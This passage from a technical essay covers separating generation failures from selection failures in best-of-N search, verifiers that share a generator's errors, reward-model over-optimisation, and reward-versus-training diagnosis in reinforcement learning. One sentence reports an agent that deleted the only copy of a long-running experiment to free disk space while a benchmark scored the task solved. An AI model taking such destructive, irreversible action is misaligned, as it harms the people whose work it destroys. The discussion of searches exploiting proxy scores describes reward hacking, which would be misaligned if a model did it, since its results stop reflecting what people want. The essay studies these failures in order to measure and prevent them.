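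On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct program even after 500 attempts, so perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 26.3% to only about 43%. When the researchers used the benchmark's public examples to choose among 50 programs, the chosen program was correct on 33.7% of tasks, and 37.1% of tasks had at least one correct program among the 50. Selection was therefore nearly as good as it could be, and in almost all remaining failures no correct program had been generated.

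A larger generator also had different effects on the two benchmarks. With 50 attempts, going from a 3B to a 32B model raised LiveCodeBench coverage from 30.3% to 42.9%, so the larger model solved tasks that the smaller one could not. On BigCodeBench, coverage stayed at about 75.5% but one-shot accuracy rose from 41.3% to 56.6%, so the larger model solved the same share of tasks more reliably.

But LiveCodeBench has a selection problem too. CodeT chose a correct program for 61% of the tasks with a correct candidate, compared with 68% on BigCodeBench. A team that improved the generator but still selected programs using model-written tests would lose much of the benefit.

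It is worth checking that the system can read the generator's output before replacing the generator. In a separate experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, only about a quarter of the answers to LiveCodeBench problems contained a code block in the format the evaluation software expected, and no answer without one passed. For 93 of the 175 tasks, none of the 50 answers had the right format. These tasks count as generation failures, but a clearer prompt or software that accepts more formats might fix some of them. On BigCodeBench, a better method of extracting code from the same model's answers raised one-shot accuracy from 9.2% to 26.7% without generating new answers.

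### The limits of coverage

Coverage rises with N even if the generator guesses at random. On multiple-choice questions with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, of the time. Picking it out would require knowledge of the subject, so classifying the remaining errors as selection failures would reveal little about the generator. The problem is smaller for programs, which are unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by chance. For tasks with short answers, it helps to compare coverage with that of random guessing, or to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

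The same set of outputs can also have high or low coverage depending on how strict the final check is. In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write tests for 300 tasks. The usual check requires the tests to fail on the original program and pass on one reference solution. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, met this standard on 59.67% of tasks. When the tests also had to accept four other valid programs and reject five invalid ones, the success rate fell to 28.00%. These are one-shot results, but coverage depends on the check in the same way.

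A stricter check can also move tasks between categories. If the program the system returned fails the new check but another program in the pool passes, a success becomes a selection failure. If no program in the pool passes, the success becomes a generation failure.

Final checks can miss serious harm as well as wrong answers. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark recorded the task as solved. A small model trained to choose among an agent's runs raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. But a benchmark that checks only the final result would count a destructive run as a correct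 candidate, overstating coverage.

Coverage is also the accuracy of a selector that has the right answer in advance, which nobody can build. Even the signature oracle uses the right answer to pick the best signature. The gap between coverage and selected accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the gain from better selection, and the achievable gain may be much smaller.

This gap can grow with N even when the generator and the selector stay the same. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p, and a verifier (a program or model that checks candidates) accepts correct candidates with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The system returns a random accepted candidate, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted, correct or not, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that the system then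 succeeds with probability

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and a/s is the probability that an accepted candidate is correct. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 but a/s does not change. With p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the results are:

| N | Coverage | Selected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 1.0 |
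| 10 | 65.1% | 43.1% | 22.0 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 49.5 |

A tally of generation and selection failures is only meaningful for a stated N, preferably the one the system will use. A team would blame nearly every failure on the generator at N = 1 and on the selector at N = 50. In Iyengar's example from the MATH benchmark, coverage reaches 98%, while accuracy from choosing the most common answer stays near 43%. With other selectors, accuracy can fall as N grows.

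### Verifiers that share the generator's mistakes

The formula above assumes that a verifier accepts every wrong answer to a task with the same probability. But some wrong answers pass almost every verifier. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

Asking more judges can make selection worse. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and a judge has a 90% chance of accepting each correct one. Of the wrong candidates, 30% are deceptive. A judge has an 80% chance of accepting each deceptive candidate and never accepts the other wrong ones. With one verdict per candidate, about 79% of the accepted candidates are correct. With a majority vote over a very large number of verdicts, every correct candidate and every deceptive one would be accepted, so only about 77% of the accepted candidates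 would be correct. Extra verdicts lower this percentage whenever they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the generator and the verifier are given the same false information. They added a misleading sentence to programming tasks, such as a claim that an input list is sorted, without changing what a correct program had to do. A model wrote 64 programs and a set of tests from the altered description, and the system returned the program that passed the largest share of the tests. They then checked the programs with hidden tests. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on two benchmarks.

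| | HumanEval+, original | HumanEval+, misleading | MBPP, original | MBPP, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot accuracy | 83.7% | 69.4% | 70.6% | 58.5% |
| Coverage | 90.5% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Selected accuracy | 85.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% | 68.7% |
| Selection failures | 4.7% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |

On MBPP, the misleading sentence did not change coverage, so the entire 6-point loss in selected accuracy came from choosing the wrong program. Across all eleven combinations of model and benchmark, selected accuracy fell by an average of 8.4 points and selection failures rose by 4.3, so about half of the loss came from selection and the rest from lower coverage.

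The model's tests contained fewer of the inputs that would have exposed the mistake. On HumanEval+, 40.6% of the 32B model's list inputs were unsorted, but this fell to 21.8% when the description claimed that lists were sorted. With a true but irrelevant sentence added instead, the share was 41.8%, so the drop was not simply a reaction to extra text.

To separate the false sentence's effect on the tests from its effect on the programs, He and colleagues kept a fixed pool of programs written from the misleading descriptions and removed the sentence only from the instructions for writing tests. Once the tests no longer reflected the same mistake as the programs, selection failures fell by 2.9 points when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the tests, 7.9 points with the 32B version and 4.3 points with GPT-4o-mini.

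Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30, all from the same source, left selection failures unchanged on HumanEval+ and reduced them by 2.6 points on MBPP. In a comparison of repairs for the 7B model on HumanEval+, selected accuracy was 77.0% without repair, 78.0% with extra tests and 76.7% with more programs. A separate check of each program's robustness, which did not rely on the false sentence, raised it to 81.8%, and a larger version of this check raised it to 82.4%. Coverage was 89.9%, so the best repair recovered about 42% of the accuracy lost in selection.

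The researchers planted these mistakes and do not estimate how often real task descriptions contain false statements. But verifiers can share a generator's mistakes without any planted error. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written each one. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A team can look for this problem by having a different model, or preferably a different kind of check, judge the same pool.

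### Sampling and scoring failures in structural biology

Researchers who predict how proteins bind also distinguish generation failures from selection failures, which they call sampling failures and scoring failures. In a sampling failure, none of the generated structures is close enough to the one found by experiment. In a scoring failure, at least one is close enough, but the program ranks a worse structure first.

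*Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson, 2026) measured how much quality is lost through poor ranking. An antibody is an immune system protein that binds to a molecule called an antigen. The researchers used several programs, including AlphaFold3, to generate 200 structures for each of 110 antibody–antigen pairs. They then compared the best structure in each pool with the one that the program rated highest. They measured quality with DockQ, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the predicted contact between the proteins matches the experimental one.

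With a single structure per pair, AlphaFold3's average DockQ was 0.29. With 200 structures per pair, the best structure averaged 0.52, but the top-ranked structure averaged 0.37. AlphaFold3 therefore achieved 0.08 of the possible 0.23 gain, about a third. For two similar programs, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, the top-ranked structure barely improved, from 0.12 to 0.14.

One version of AlphaFold2 hid random parts of the data about related proteins, which made its structures more varied. A single structure from this version averaged 0.138, compared with 0.163 from ordinary AlphaFold2, but with many samples it generated better structures than any other AlphaFold2 version in the study. Much of this advantage disappeared in the ranking. With 30 or more structures, a version that used only a small sample of the related proteins had equally good top-ranked structures.

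An average DockQ does not show how many pairs failed in each way, because an average of 0.52 could come from a mixture of excellent structures and useless ones. Counting failures requires a threshold, which should depend on the purpose. *AI-augmented physics-based docking for antibody-antigen complex prediction* accepts a DockQ of 0.23 for finding roughly where an antibody binds, but requires 0.49 for designing antibodies. In *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antigen and nanobody docking*, the top-ranked structure from one AlphaFold3 run exceeded 0.23 for 38.1% of antibodies but reached 0.80 for only 11.0%. Maheshwari and Brylinski's count of sampling failures for ZDOCK also depended on the standard they used.

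Sampling failures remain common for antibodies. *AlphaFold and Docking Approaches for Antibody–Antigen and Other Targets* cites a benchmark in which massive sampling with AlphaFold2 produced no nearly correct structure for about half of the antibody–antigen pairs, so better ranking could not have helped with those. More sampling may still help with other pairs, despite the weak ranking. AlphaFold3's developers reported a 60% success rate with 1,000 runs per pair, above the 38.1% from a single run, though the two figures come from different sets of antibodies.

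What counts as a scoring failure also depends on how many structures the user can examine. Fromm and colleagues counted only the top-ranked structure, but they point out that the CASP contest allowed up to five per target and that submitting five varied structures would narrow the gap to the best one in the pool. A laboratory that can test five structures should count a scoring failure only when the pool contains a good structure and none of the five chosen is good.

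## Increasing search effort while watching score and quality

Counts of search and scoring errors describe a system at one level of search effort. To see what further searching would achieve, a team can rerun the system with more effort and record the score and quality of what it returns. In the earlier example with five candidates, increasing the effort in steps would have raised the score from −5.0 to −3.0 while quality fell from 0.4 to 0.0.

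### The procedure

1. Choose search budgets that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates. Equal steps would waste effort, because each added candidate usually brings less than the one before.
2. Run the system on the same tasks at every budget, without changing the score, the model or the prompts.
3. At each budget, record the average score of the returned outputs and their average quality, using a measure of quality that plays no part in the search.
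4. Plot both averages against the budget.

| Score | Quality | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The search was the limit over this range of budgets |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | The score is the limit |
| Flat | Flat | The search has reached the maximum or got stuck |

Each reading holds only for the budgets tested. Quality that rises up to 64 candidates may fall by 1,000.

For best-of-N, one large pool of candidates per task gives the whole curve. Sort the n candidates from the lowest score to the highest. If there are no ties, the candidate in position i has the highest score in a random subset of N with probability

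C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N),

because the other N − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. With a pool of four and N = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting each candidate's quality by its probability gives the expected quality at that N, with much less noise than drawing a few subsets.

Beam search needs a separate run for each width, and a wider beam occasionally returns a lower-scoring output than a narrower one. Keeping the best-scoring output across the widths tried so far prevents these drops in score from obscuring the trend.

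Average accuracy can also stay level while extra search makes results worse on some tasks. This happens if 30 tasks go from wrong to right between two budgets and 30 others go from right to wrong. Counting both kinds of change makes the harm visible.

### When the score stops rising

A flat score can mean that no better-scoring output exists. This is easy to recognise when the score has a known ceiling, as when a program passes all 16 of the available tests. Otherwise, the team has to look for a higher-scoring output by some other route:

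- Score the reference outputs. If any of them scores higher than the output on the plateau, the search is stuck.
- Restart the search from different random choices. If the runs stop at different scores, at least some of them are stuck. If they all stop at the same score, that is only weak evidence of a maximum, since they may share a weakness.
- Try a different kind of search at a similar cost.
- On small inputs, use exact search or an upper bound.

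In image generation, trying a different kind of search revealed that another search was stuck. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei et al., 2026) compares two models that build images from sequences of tokens. In one, each token describes a patch of the image, and the sequence starts in the upper left corner. In the other, the first tokens describe the whole image roughly and later ones add detail. The paper measures results with CLIPScore, which rates how well an image matches its description.

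The two models did about equally well without search. With the patch-based model, beam search gained very little from more computation, but best-of-N reached better results with similar computation. Better-scoring images therefore existed, but beam search did not find them. Best-of-N scored only finished images, while beam search had to score unfinished ones, and the upper left corner of an image reveals little about the rest. With the other model, whose unfinished images already show the whole scene, beam search improved quickly.

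A team that looked only at the flat beam-search curve might have wrongly replaced the score. Wide beams in translation can lead to the same mistake, since most of the search errors remained after a tenfold increase in width.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Even when search improves quality, the score usually exaggerates the improvement. Suppose N candidates all have a true quality of 0, and each score equals the quality plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the search picks the highest one, which is likely to contain a lot of positive noise.

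The highest of the N scores is below x only if all N are, which has probability Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one normal draw is below x. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹, where φ is the normal density. The expected highest score is therefore

E(N) = ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx.

This is about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. All of it is error, because every candidate has a true quality of 0.

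Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where a company might estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. If three projects are equally good and their estimates have unit noise, the chosen project falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. A decision-maker who sees this happen repeatedly may come to distrust the analysts, even if none of their estimates is biased.

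The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to be chosen for its true value rather than for noise. The table shows results for three options whose true values are equally spaced, with the gap measured in standard deviations of the noise. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced figures that were too low because of a simulation error.

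| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to pull noisy estimates further. If quality U has mean μ and variance v, and the score adds independent normal noise with variance w, then

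E[U | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) × v / (v + w).

Suppose μ = 0 and v = 1. An option with a score of 3 and a noise variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75, while one with a score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6, so the lower-scoring option is the better choice. But if every candidate has the same noise variance, as is often assumed in best-of-N, the adjustment corrects the estimate of the winner's quality but leaves the ranking unchanged.

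When quality U and the noise have the same variance, quality makes up half of the winner's score on average. This follows from symmetry, because if both have the same distribution with mean 0, they contribute equally to a high sum on average. With both variances equal to 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the winner's expected score is √2 × E(N).

| N | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Inflation |
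|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Quality keeps rising even as the gap between score and quality widens, so a widening gap alone is no reason to stop searching. Over-optimisation begins only when further search lowers quality.

A team can measure the inflation directly if its score estimates the probability that an answer is correct. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) measures calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) only on the answers that best-of-N selects. A verifier can be well calibrated on random candidates yet give the selected answers an average probability of 90% when only 75% are correct.

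### What makes quality fall

Independent normal noise can't explain a fall in quality, so the score must have some other fault, which may be that a few outputs have enormous errors. Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution and the score is exactly right, except that one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug. The bug is equally likely to affect good and bad candidates, and it adds a bonus so large and variable that quality no longer affects which of the buggy candidates scores highest. If any of the N candidates in the pool triggers the bug, the winner is effectively a random candidate, with an expected quality of 0. Otherwise, the best candidate wins, with an expected quality of E(N). The overall expected quality is 0.999ᴺ × E(N).

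| N | Chance that no candidate triggers the bug | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.00 |

This score ranks about 99.9% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would make it look excellent.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They modelled stronger search as picking a random output whose score exceeds a threshold t, then raising t. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the chosen output returns to the average for all outputs as t grows. Extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors, so they give almost no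 information about quality.

Expected quality instead rises without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent with a light enough tail, such as that of a normal distribution.

Independent heavy-tailed errors can undo the gains from search, but in the limit they don't make the result worse than a random output, whereas systematic errors can. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, while a score learned from answers of 100 to 300 words keeps rising with length. A small search returns answers of about 300 words, which people like. A larger search finds answers of 1,000 words, which score higher but may be worse than an average answer.

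Errors can also depend on quality in less obvious ways. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score equals quality outside the range −1 to 1, and within that range it has unbiased normal noise with a variance of 4. High scores then come almost entirely from outputs within the range that received large positive noise, because outputs with equally high quality are far rarer. As the score rises, expected quality approaches 1, because outputs near the top of the range need the least noise to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but they are right that quality stops improving even though the noise is unbiased and light-tailed.

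### An experiment with an artificial standard of quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), researchers at OpenAI were the first to systematically measure over-optimisation in language models trained on human preferences. Measuring quality at many budgets would have required many human judgements, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality.

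The gold model compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then searched for responses with high proxy scores and recorded the gold scores as well. They searched using best-of-N and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that its responses score higher.

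To put the two methods on a common scale, the researchers measured how far each one moved the distribution of responses away from the original model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For best-of-N they used the formula

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

and they defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence. This distance grows very slowly with N. It is 1.9 for N = 100, 2.4 for N = 1,000 and 3.2 for N = 60,000.

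With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. The fitted curves, measured from the original model's average, were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

with different values of α and β for each method and reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak gain is 1.25 at an N of about 1,400, and by N = 60,000 the gain has fallen to 1.16. The drop looks small because N has to grow so much to increase d by a little.

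If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the winner's score and quality both grow roughly in proportion to d. Random noise therefore reduces α but doesn't make quality peak. The researchers attribute most of the −βd² term to responses unlike those the proxy learned from, such as very long ones.

The best-of-N formula passed a serious test. The researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted. They also found that:

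- larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality held up better under heavy search;
- proxies trained on more comparisons did better, but those with fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance;
- a larger language model gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance;
- reinforcement learning travelled much further than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the effort of different search methods.

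Plotted against the proxy score instead of distance, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The main limit of the experiment is that the gold model stands in for human judgement. The researchers could measure how far the proxy departed from the gold model, but not how far either departed from what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy might follow the gold model more closely than it would follow human judgement. All the main experiments used one set of tasks and models related to GPT-3, and only two sizes of language model. The formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails at very small distances, where it has an infinite slope.

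*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, which suggests that the exact formula matters less than the general shape.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy-tailed errors could explain such falls in quality. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a version of Llama, and the scores were roughly normal. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores also found none high enough to suggest heavy tails. They conclude that the fall in the OpenAI experiment more likely happened because the errors depended on quality. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the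 distribution of scores rather than of errors, used different reward models from OpenAI's, and could have missed an error that affects one response in a million.

### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived limits on how much quality best-of-N can lose. They assume that the score has a known root-mean-square error ε, averaged over the generating model's responses, and that the model produces good responses often enough. They measure the second condition with a coefficient C, which they call "coverage" and which is better when lower. If the aim is to match a policy that always answers correctly, and the model answers correctly with probability p, then C can be as low as 1/p. This coverage differs from the share of tasks with a correct candidate.

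Leaving out constant factors, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss compared with the good policy is at most

C × ln(1/ε) / N + ε√N.

The first term is the risk that the pool contains nothing good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk that the search picks an overrated response. It has a short derivation:

1. A response can win only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of winning is at most N times its probability in a single draw.
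2. The average squared error of the winner is therefore at most N times the average squared error of a single draw, or Nε².
3. The average size of an error can't exceed its root-mean-square, so the winner's error averages at most ε√N.

With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1, the whole range of quality, at N = 10,000. Whether the loss reaches this limit depends on how the error is distributed. If every score is off by 0.01, the earlier bound of 2ε applies and the loss is at most 0.02, however large N is. But ε would also be 0.01 if the score were exact except for one response in 10,000, which was worthless but scored as perfect. A pool of 10,000 would include such a response about 63% of the time.

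Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to ε√N, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed loss of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. These are worst-case results, and the researchers add that the bounds may be too pessimistic because root-mean-square error may not be the tightest way to describe a reward model's faults.

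Their experiments show how much the accuracy gain from search depends on the score. They used Phi-3-Mini to generate answers and best-of-N search with N = 8,192 throughout, changing only the reward model. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini without search on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
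|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +21.7 |

The same search hurt results on GSM8K with one reward model and clearly helped with the others. The largest reward model, ARMO-RM, did much worse than LLAMA-RM on MATH. With OASST on GSM8K, accuracy rose at first and then fell as search effort increased, while the score kept rising, so the team should change the score first. Huang and colleagues note that the N at which quality starts to fall may be impossible to know for an individual prompt.

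### Why yes/no verifiers usually level off

If the score is instead a verifier's yes or no and the system returns a random accepted candidate, accuracy on a task rises with N towards a ceiling and never falls, according to the formula from Iyengar given earlier.

Iyengar also shows when the ceiling starts to matter. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at an average rate f, the success rate is within N × f of what it would be if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer. With f = 0.001, wrong acceptances lower the success rate by at most one percentage point at N = 10. At N = 1,000 the bound is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. A trial with small N can therefore make a faulty verifier look nearly perfect.

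Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) found a similar ceiling with a different method in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. They treat selection as changing the model's distribution of responses into a better one, with a limit on how far the distribution may move. They define this limit with the same kind of coefficient as Huang and colleagues' C. As in Iyengar's formula, the verifier accepts correct responses at one fixed rate and wrong ones at another.

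For methods that draw responses one at a time, they find three regimes:

- With a small budget, the loss compared with the best permitted distribution grows with the budget. Accuracy can still rise, because the best permitted distribution is improving too.
- With a medium budget, the loss can shrink if the verifier is informative and strict enough.
- With a large budget, the loss stays constant at a level set by the verifier's accuracy and the model's own.

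That final loss is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so the ceiling on accuracy is the same as in Iyengar's formula. In the earlier example, where the verifier accepted 10% of wrong responses, the ceiling was 50%, and more search could not raise it. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong responses, the ceiling would rise to about 91%.

The analysis assumes that the system knows how often the verifier accepts a response, but the researchers also tested the effect of a wrong estimate of that rate. Their main theorems on best-of-N assume a perfect verifier. In experiments with an imperfect verifier, the loss still fell as N increased within the permitted budget.

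The two analyses reach different conclusions about large budgets because they assume different errors. A yes/no verifier with fixed error rates can't rate one accepted answer above another, so further search can't favor the bad answers among those it accepts. A numerical score can rate a few bad answers above every good one, and choosing the highest-scoring answer then selects one of those bad answers more often as N grows.

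### Keeping the quality measure independent

None of these readings works if the quality measure shares the score's errors. In the extreme case, the team measures quality with the score itself. Both curves then rise together, and the team concludes that it should search more, no matter how bad the outputs are.

Partial overlap is harder to notice. With equal variances and N = 100, the winner's score of 3.55 consists of about 1.77 of quality and 1.77 of error. If the quality measure contains half of that error, measured quality is 1.77 + 0.89 = 2.66, which overstates the gain by 50%.

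In the image-generation experiments, Gao, Rezaei and colleagues ran the same beam search with eight different scores, then evaluated the results by all eight. Searching with a given score always produced the best results by that score, so a team that used CLIPScore to choose between them would have picked CLIPScore. Searching with any of the eight also improved results by the other measures, so some of the gain was real. But the researchers saw that, with enough computation, search could exploit weaknesses in the score.

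Another of their experiments searched for images that resembled a reference picture according to a measure called DreamSim, and evaluated them with measures that the search had not used. Two other measures of resemblance rose by 18.4 and 8.4 points, which suggests that the images really did resemble the reference more closely. A measure of how well the images followed the written prompt fell from 34.1 to 33.1, and neither this decline nor the improvement in the other measures would have been visible from the DreamSim score alone.

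Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) tests code generation with increasingly strong filters. The strongest filter consists of all the public and private tests, which also define a correct program. Any program it accepts is correct by definition, so the filter shows the best result that selection could achieve, but it can't show whether the tests miss bugs.

Iyengar notes that repeated verdicts on one candidate are related, so a second run of the same verifier is not an independent measure. Human judgements, tests written separately from the ones used in selection, or a model trained on different data are safer, and it helps to compare two of them.

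A team also needs to measure quality on different tasks from the ones it used to choose N. If it tries ten values of N and reports the quality of the best one on the same tasks, it is reporting the highest of ten noisy estimates, so the optimiser's curse applies to that result.

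## Applying the test when training is the search

Training a model is also a search. The candidates are settings of a network's weights, and the score is a reward or a measure of how well the network fits its training data. If the trained model behaves badly, either the training missed better weights or bad weights scored well. The comparison test can distinguish these cases, but the scores are harder to compare fairly than the probabilities of two sentences.

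### Policies, rewards and returns

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s, such as a helicopter's position and speed, and takes an action a, such as moving the controls. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A neural network usually computes these probabilities, so its weights θ determine the policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a complete run.

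The reward function gives each step t a number r_t. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, often with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is between 0 and 1. The same policy can produce different trajectories, because of wind or its own random choices, so the score S(θ) of a policy is its average return. Training adjusts θ to raise S(θ), and the candidate space contains every policy that the network can represent.

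These definitions also fit language models. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) treats the question as the first state and each token of the answer as an action. Each later state is the question plus the tokens written so far.

### The helicopter and the human pilot

In Ng's example, a controller has learned to land a helicopter with its engine off (autorotation), but its landings are bumpier than a human pilot's and seem less safe. Ng compares the reward for the human's trajectory, R(T_human), with the reward for the controller's, R(T_out).

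- If R(T_human) > R(T_out), the reward function correctly prefers the human's landing, and training has failed to find a policy that earns as much. The team should work on the learning algorithm.
- If R(T_human) ≤ R(T_out), the reward function rates the worse landing at least as high. The team should work on the reward.

Suppose a safe landing earns 100 points, minus 10 for each unit on a bumpiness scale and a penalty for each metre from the intended spot. The table shows the returns for two landings under two possible distance penalties.

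| | Bumpiness | Distance | Return at 2 points per metre | Return at 5 points per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 2 | 10 m | 60 | 30 |
| Controller | 5 | 1 m | 48 | 45 |

If the controller was trained with the smaller penalty, the human pilot's landing scores higher and the fault is in the training. If it was trained with the larger penalty, the controller's landing scores higher, so the reward puts too much weight on distance. The pilot's own goals do not matter, because the test scores both landings with the controller's reward. Inferring the pilot's objective is a different problem.

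### Average returns over many flights

The test has to compare average rewards over many flights. Suppose the pilot always earns 40 points, while the controller earns 60 on 95% of its flights and crashes on the other 5%, earning −1,000. The controller's average is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 7, so the reward function correctly ranks the pilot higher and the fault is in the training. Comparing only one flight by each would wrongly blame the reward function 95% of the time.

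Rare disasters also mean that it takes many flights to estimate an average return reliably. The controller's return has a standard deviation of about 231 points, so its average over 100 flights has a standard error of 23, which is large compared with the true difference of 33. Over 1,000 flights, the standard error falls to about 7. Few teams can fly that often, so they usually need a simulator. The pilot and the controller should face the same simulated starting heights and winds.

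Training is a second source of chance. A speech recogniser makes many errors that a team can tally, but a training run returns only one policy. Repeating the run with different random seeds shows whether the test's result is typical or due to one unlucky run.

### Whether the controller could fly the human's trajectory

Blaming the training assumes that some policy in the candidate space could do what the pilot did. Such a policy may not exist if the controller adjusts the rotor less often than a person does, can't move it as far, or lacks information the pilot gets by looking out of the window. If it doesn't, more training can't reproduce the reference, as with an unreachable translation.

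Replaying the pilot's control movements through the controller's own interface tests the mechanical limits, at least in a simulator that can repeat the same wind. To also test the network, the team can train it to imitate the pilot and measure its average return. If the imitator gets a higher average return than the original controller, the candidate space contains a better policy that the original training missed. If the imitator does badly, the result is inconclusive, because imitation is also a search and may have failed.

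### The reward that training actually used

Discounting can reverse the test's result. Suppose the pilot earns 100 points for a landing that takes 300 steps, while the controller earns 60 for a rougher landing that takes 200, and neither earns anything before touching down. Without discounting, the pilot's landing scores higher. With γ = 0.99, the pilot's return is 100 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9, and the controller's is 60 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 8.0. If training used γ = 0.99, it found the higher-scoring of the two landings, and the team should change the discount.

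The comparison also has to include any terms added to the reward. In language models, the training objective often subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, so a policy with a higher reward can still have a lower score. Reward shaping adds bonuses for progress towards the goal. DeepMind (2020) warns that these bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based".

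A potential-based bonus starts from a function Φ(s) that rates each state, such as how far a boat has come along a course. Moving from state s to state s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

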